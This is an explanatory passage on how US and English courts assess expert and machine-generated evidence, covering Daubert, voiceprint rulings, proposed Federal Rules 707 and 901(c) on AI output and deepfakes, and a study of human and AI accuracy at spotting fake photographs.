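In a US trial, the judge decides whether the jury may hear a piece of evidence (its admissibility), and the jury decides how much it proves (its weight). An expert who wants to testify that model M wrote a document must usually convince the judge that the method behind the claim is reliable. A party who only wants to play a recording and say it is genuine faces a much lower standard.

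### Two American tests for expert evidence

The older test comes from *Frye v. United States* (1923). James Frye, on trial for murder, wanted an expert to testify about an early lie detector based on blood pressure. A federal appeals court excluded the testimony because the method had not gained general acceptance in its field. New York, Washington and several other states still use the *Frye* test.

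Whether a method counts as generally accepted depends heavily on whom the judge includes in the field. Voiceprint examiners accepted voiceprints long after many speech scientists had rejected them. A judge who asked only companies that sell AI detectors would probably find more acceptance than one who asked statisticians. General acceptance is also a poor substitute for testing, since hair and bite-mark examiners accepted their methods for decades without knowing the error rates.

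In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court replaced the Frye test in federal courts. Judges now have to assess for themselves whether an expert's reasoning is sound and fits the case. The court suggested that they consider:

- whether anyone has tested the method;
- whether it has been through peer review and publication;
- its known or potential error rate;
- whether there are standards for how examiners use it;
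- whether the field generally accepts it.

No single factor is decisive, and the court set no maximum error rate. It later ruled that a judge may exclude an opinion if the gap between the data and the conclusion is too wide (*General Electric v. Joiner*, 1997). It also ruled that the judge's duty to check reliability extends to experts who rely on experience (*Kumho Tire v. Carmichael*, 1999), which would include a linguist who claims to recognise M's prose by eye.

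Federal Rule of Evidence 702 now contains the main requirements for expert testimony. The expert's knowledge must help the jury, the testimony must be based on sufficient facts or data and be the product of reliable principles and methods, and the opinion must reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case. Since December 2023, the rule has said explicitly that the party offering the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets these requirements. According to a report by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the panel of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to the federal rules, many courts had been leaving these requirements to the jury as questions of weight.

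The "more likely than not" standard applies to the reliability of the testimony, not to the claim that M wrote the document. An expert can therefore offer weak evidence if the method is sound and the expert describes the strength of the evidence honestly. Suppose an expert uses Modarres and colleagues' eight-family classifier, which has a published test and a known error rate, in a dispute over which of two closely related Llama models wrote a text. If the expert reports the likelihood ratio of 31 that applies to unrelated families, the opinion should fail the last requirement of Rule 702, because the evidence supports a ratio of only about 2. PCAST also distinguished between a valid method and a valid application. The expert would have a better case for admission by reporting the ratio of 2, although the judge might decide that such weak evidence would not help the jury.

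### Authentication requires less

Rule 901 covers authentication, which means showing that an item is what a party says it is. The party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find the item genuine. For example, a judge might think there is a 30% chance that a recording is authentic, but accept that a reasonable juror who believed the witness could put the chance above 50%. Rule 901 would then let the jury hear the recording.

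The rule lets anyone identify a voice if they have heard the speaker in circumstances that connect the speaker with the voice. A man's sister can identify him on a recording without taking a test, but a phonetician who gives an expert opinion on the same recording may have to defend an error rate.

Rule 901(b)(9) lets a party authenticate the output of a process or system by showing that it produces an accurate result. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses a law professor's call to abolish this provision. Under Rule 902(13), a qualified person can certify a machine's output in writing instead of testifying. A party might use these rules to put a detector's report before a jury, but certifying that the report came from the detector doesn't show that the detector's conclusion is correct.

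Developers' logs fit these rules much better than fingerprints do. An employee who maintains the logs can explain how the system records each output and can produce the entry that matches the disputed text. The other side can still challenge the records, but nobody has to interpret the text's style.

### Voice comparison in US courts

US courts have already dealt with a forensic method, voiceprint comparison, that seemed more accurate than it was. *Assessing the Admissibility of a New Generation of Forensic Voice Comparison Testimony* (Morrison and Thompson, 2017) cites published rulings from 1967 to 1999 in which courts admitted expert evidence about voices 22 times and excluded it 15 times. Most of this evidence came from examiners who compared voiceprints, usually while also listening to the recordings.

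Courts still ruled inconsistently on voiceprint evidence after Daubert. Alaska's highest court allowed it in 1999 and a federal appeals court excluded it in 2000, but each said its decision applied only to the case before it. That caution was reasonable because the method's accuracy depends on the recordings.

In *United States v. Angleton* (2003), the defence offered voiceprint evidence, and a federal judge in Texas excluded it after a long hearing. She found that scientists did not widely accept the method, that researchers and practitioners disputed its accuracy, and that its error rates were unknown and varied widely with the conditions. Tosi's large experiment three decades earlier had not settled how often examiners erred in conditions it had not tested. Morrison and Thompson found no reported case since *Angleton* in which voiceprint testimony had survived a Daubert challenge.

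Experts who relied on listening alone did no better. Harry Hollien, a phonetician, wrote that this approach had satisfied Daubert in more than 150 cases. Morrison and Thompson asked him for references but received none, and they found no published ruling that admitted it under Daubert.

In *United States v. Arce-Lopez* (2013), a federal court in Puerto Rico excluded a voice expert because the judge thought jurors were "perfectly well-equipped" to compare the recordings with the voices of witnesses they heard in court. Morrison and Thompson disagreed because ordinary listeners vary greatly in how well they recognise speakers and tend to overestimate their own ability. Excluding an untested expert may be right, but it leaves the comparison to jurors whose accuracy is also untested.

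Courts have considered the newer automatic methods of speaker recognition less often. In 2015, prosecutors in a New York terrorism case, *United States v. Ahmed*, offered testimony from an expert who combined automatic speaker recognition with listening and acoustic measurements. The court held an extensive hearing on whether to admit the testimony, but the case ended in a plea agreement before the judge ruled. FBI examiners used voiceprints until 2011 and then switched to automatic methods, in both cases only for investigations.

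### England and Wales

Courts in England and Wales have no direct equivalent of the Daubert test. At common law, an expert may testify on matters outside the jury's ordinary knowledge if the expert is suitably qualified and the opinion has a sufficiently reliable scientific basis. In 2011 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, proposed a stricter statutory test for criminal trials. The government declined to legislate, but the senior judiciary put much of the proposal into practice directions for the criminal courts.

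The directions list factors that a judge may consider, including the quality of the data, the validity of the methods, the margin of uncertainty and whether other experts have reviewed the material. Under the directions, an expert who infers a conclusion from findings should also explain how safe that inference is. An expert on AI text would therefore have to explain both how the detector calculated its score and how that score supports the claim that M wrote the essay.

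To identify voices, UK courts have relied mainly on experts who listen to recordings and measure features of the speech. In *R v Robb* (1991), the Court of Appeal in London upheld the use of a phonetician's opinion based on listening alone, even though most specialists thought acoustic measurements were also needed. In *R v O'Doherty* (2002), Northern Ireland's Court of Appeal required acoustic analysis as well, with some exceptions, but that ruling does not bind English courts. Measurements give the other side something to check, but they don't test the expert's final judgement.

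### Early rulings on AI-related evidence

Two state courts that use the Frye test have considered evidence produced with the help of an AI system. In *State of Washington v. Puloka* (2024), a murder case, the defence wanted to show the jury a phone video that AI software had sharpened by adding detail the phone had not recorded. The judge excluded the enhanced version because forensic video analysts did not generally accept the technique, but the jury could still see the original.

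In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York dispute over a family trust, an expert on damages had used Microsoft's Copilot chatbot to check his calculations but could not recall what he had typed or explain how Copilot reached its answers. The judge asked Copilot the same investment question on three court computers and got three different answers, from about $948,000 to $951,000. He ruled that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it, and that the evidence should go through a Frye hearing.

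Neither case concerned who or what wrote a document, but many detectors are AI systems too. A party that offers a detector's result may have to show that specialists accept the method and that the other side can repeat the test. *Weber* is especially relevant to anyone who asks a general-purpose chatbot who wrote a text, since the answer may change from one attempt to the next. The examiner should keep the exact prompt, the model version and every answer, including the unhelpful ones.

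In *Newby v. Adelphi University* (January 2026), a New York court set aside the university's finding that a student had used AI to write an essay. When New York courts review a university's discipline, they generally ask whether it followed its own rules and whether its decision had a rational basis. The university does not have to meet the Frye test. A court can therefore rule for either side without deciding whether the detector is accurate, so a student's loss would not establish that it works.

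### The proposed rule on AI output

Suppose a company sues a former employee, and a human resources manager testifies that she pasted his report into a detector, which labeled it "AI-generated". Rule 702 would apply if an expert gave this testimony. It is less clear that the rule applies to a witness who only ran the detector and can't explain the result.

Proposed Rule 707 would extend the requirements for expert opinions to some machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert. The version that the judiciary published for comment in August 2025 covered output that would count as expert testimony if it came from a person. It exempted the output of "simple scientific instruments."

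Of the 59 written comments that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules received, only three supported the rule without reservation. Another 27 wanted changes and 27 opposed it. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed it, on the ground that AI output often functions like expert testimony. Critics made several objections:

- *Too broad.* Most commenters thought that "machine-generated" covered too much. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a legal advocacy group, pointed out that it included technology that isn't AI.
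- *Counterproductive.* The foundation also argued that the rule would encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence. A rule on how to admit AI output without an expert could look like an invitation to leave the expert out.
- *Unnecessary.* One person who submitted testimony for a January 2026 hearing had searched for cases in which a party offered generative AI's conclusions without an expert and found none, according to the testimony packet published by U.S. Courts (2026).
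- *Tied to the wrong test.* Some wanted separate requirements for AI instead of those in Rule 702. Evidence from the same program would then face one test with an expert and another without.

Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, disputed the claim that there is no problem yet, telling the committee that her colleagues were already seeing such evidence in criminal cases. She distinguished between software that copies a phone's contents and an AI tool that infers relationships from them. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, added that under the current rules a judge could admit that kind of inference through an ordinary witness with no test of its reliability. A search of published rulings would miss evidence that nobody challenged, so it can't show that the problem doesn't exist.

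In May 2026 the committee discussed a revised draft that covers "artificial intelligence" instead of all machine output, drops the exemption for simple instruments, requires notice to the other side and repeats the requirements of Rule 702 in full. The party offering the evidence would ordinarily need an expert to explain to the judge how the system reliably produced it. In "exceptional circumstances" the judge could rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests that show a low error rate.

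The draft's explanatory note would help anyone challenging a weak attribution claim. Under the note, judges should consider whether the training data represent the population in the case, whether someone has validated the system in sufficiently similar circumstances, whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated it, and whether the other side can access it. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the result unless an expert can describe how the system was trained and show that its error rate is low. A neural-network detector could be admitted under that exception if it was tested in conditions similar to those of the case.

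The new definition could itself cause disputes. It covers systems that make "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". A trained classifier probably qualifies. A party could argue that the rule doesn't apply to a watermark detector that only counts green tokens, because counting is just arithmetic, even though a jury would need as much help interpreting its result as it would a classifier's.

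The committee preferred this draft to two stricter ones that always required an expert, but it decided not to publish it yet for another round of comments. The Justice Department would rather have no Rule 707, because it thinks judges can already demand an expert when they need one. The committee agreed to consult AI specialists and practising lawyers at its autumn meeting.

### Deepfakes and the draft of Rule 901(c)

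Rule 707 concerns output that everyone agrees came from AI. The committee has also drafted a Rule 901(c) for disputes over whether an item is genuine or fabricated. A party who claims that generative AI made or altered an item would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that it did. The party offering the item would then have to convince the judge that it is more likely than not authentic.

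| Rule | What the judge must find before the jury sees the item |
|---|---|
| Rule 901 now | A reasonable jury could find the item authentic |
| Draft Rule 901(c), after a supported challenge | The item is more likely than not authentic |

Under the draft, the judge who saw a 30% chance that the recording was authentic would have to exclude it once the other side had supported its challenge. Today, a witness can usually authenticate a video by recognising the people in it. The draft would ordinarily require more, because a witness could also recognise the people in a good fake.

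The first step is meant to stop lawyers from calling every inconvenient video a deepfake. Law student Audrey Mitchell describes a case in which a court let the defence ask an agent whether a video was AI-manipulated, although the defence lawyer could offer no support for the theory. If jurors come to doubt all recordings, people caught on genuine ones can benefit, an effect known as the "liar's dividend".

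A detector's verdict might be enough for the first step, but it shouldn't always be. Suppose a detector is 50 times as likely to flag a fabricated video as a genuine one, and one in a hundred videos of this kind is fabricated. A flagged video then has about a 34% chance of being fabricated, so if the party has no other evidence, a reasonable person should conclude that the video is probably genuine.

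Elizabeth Shapiro of the Justice Department asked how anyone could support a challenge if the best deepfakes are undetectable. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts the committee's proposals, replied that other evidence could reveal them, such as which device a file came from or whether it fits among the genuine files stored with it. Judge Jesse Furman, the committee's chair, thought a defendant might quite easily support a challenge with a sworn statement that he was not the person in the video. On these views, the first step risks stopping either nearly every challenge or hardly any.

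Members also disagreed about whether courts need the rule. In a survey of federal trial judges, only 15 of 931 respondents (1.6%) had encountered a deepfake challenge. Opponents argued that judges have long dealt with forgeries and that presenting fake evidence is already a crime. Supporters replied that AI fakes are easier to make and harder to detect. The survey covered only challenges, so it would have missed fakes that no one challenged. One respondent described a defendant who had fabricated audiovisual evidence that led to another person's indictment.

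In May the committee put off a decision on this draft too. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee on Evidence*, from Lawyers for Civil Justice (LCJ), a group that represents corporate defendants, describes a symposium planned for October 2026 to examine whether the two rules are necessary and workable. PolicyRisk's *Judicial Committee Schedules Another Meeting on Evidence Rules* lists the committee's meeting for October 15 in Boston. The next day, International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reported warnings from OpenAI and Meta that deepfakes could cause difficulties for US courts.

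The warnings do not seem to have hurried the judiciary. According to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, concerns about burdens on lawyers, the slow pace of rulemaking and the definition of AI have held up the project, and officials are "inching toward mothballing" it. Furman said in May that Rule 901(c) could not take effect before December 2028, even if the judiciary published it that summer. The judiciary did not publish it then, so the earliest date is now probably December 2029. Many of the image generators and detectors that the committee heard about will be out of date by then.

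### Can judges and jurors recognise a fake?

Leaving authenticity to judges and juries makes sense only if they can tell real evidence from fake, or at least know when they can't. The federal rules rest on this assumption without stating it, according to a paper presented in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026).

Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, tested the premise on the kind of photographs people submit in everyday disputes, such as dented cars, spoiled food and receipts. They collected 200 real photographs. GPT-4o wrote a detailed description of each one, and six image generators each made a picture from every description, producing 1,200 fakes in all. 136 people without forensic training each judged 20 images, half of them real. Four general-purpose AI models judged all 1,400 images.

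People were right 64.8% of the time when they gave a definite answer. They mistook 34.6% of the fakes for real photographs and 35.8% of the real photographs for fakes. None of the four models classified a real photograph as fake, but on average they missed more than half of the fakes.

The table shows these results as likelihood ratios. A model that made no errors on 200 photographs could still have a false positive rate as high as 1.5%, so the ratios for the models' "fake" verdicts use that rate.

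| Who judged which fakes | Fakes recognised | Ratio for a fake after "fake" | Ratio for a real photo after "real" |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, all generators | 65.4% | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| People, Gemini-3-Pro-Image | 48.5% | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Average model, all generators | 44.1% | At least 30 | 1.8 |
| Average model, Gemini-3-Pro-Image | 5.9% | At least 4 | 1.1 |

People called 48.5% of images by Gemini-3-Pro-Image, a Google generator, fake, and 35.8% of real photographs. Tan and colleagues describe the 48.5% as no better than chance, which is slightly too harsh, because people who saw no difference would have called only about 35.8% of the generated images fake. But the difference is of little use in court. People were about 1.4 times as likely to call an image fake if it was generated, so if a court thinks a photograph is 50% likely to be fake, one person's judgment that it is fake raises that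 to only about 58%.

A model's "fake" verdict is much stronger evidence than a "real" verdict, which is nearly worthless when the image may have come from a good generator. A judge who asked a chatbot about a disputed photograph would learn almost nothing from the answer "real", however confident it sounded. The models were less accurate when they stated higher confidence. GPT-5.1 was right 65% of the time at confidence level 5 and 29% of the time at level 7, the highest level. People, by contrast, were more often right when they were more confident.

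Asking several models barely helps either. All four missed the same 38.8% of the fakes; if their errors had been independent, they would all have missed only about 10%. People and models made rather different mistakes, so combining them would catch more fakes, but both were wrong on 15.2% of the images. Three specialised detectors did worse than the general-purpose models, catching between 0% and 9.2% of the fakes. All three were openly available, and two dated from 2020 and 2023, so the result doesn't show how well current commercial products would perform.

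The participants could not zoom in, question a witness or compare the photograph with other evidence, all of which would make a court's task easier. But the researchers had warned them that some images were fake, and jurors, who may get no such warning, might be less suspicious. Nearly all the written explanations were originally in Chinese, and the images showed objects and scenes rather than crimes or surveillance footage, so the exact percentages may not apply to a US courtroom.

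Mistaking real photographs for fakes matters as much as missing the fakes. People rejected 51.3% of the genuine receipts, often because of creases and crooked text that are normal on crumpled paper. A jury told to look for AI artefacts might become more suspicious of genuine evidence without getting better at spotting fakes.

Rebecca Delfino, a law professor, proposed that judges rather than juries rule on authenticity, according to Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews*. Capra defended the larger role that draft Rule 901(c) gives judges partly by arguing that they will gain experience. But experience will improve their judgement only if they find out when they were wrong, and they will seldom learn that a photograph they admitted was fake. In the experiment, people were no more accurate on the last five images than on the first five.

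Judges may not be able to rely on software instead, since in both real trials of the Canadian court tool, its algorithms disagreed too much to help. The stronger argument for Rule 901(c) is that it would change what the parties have to produce. To show that a disputed photograph is more likely than not authentic, a party might have to provide the original file, the phone that took it and a witness who was there. A judge can assess that evidence without seeing any difference between a real photograph and a fake.
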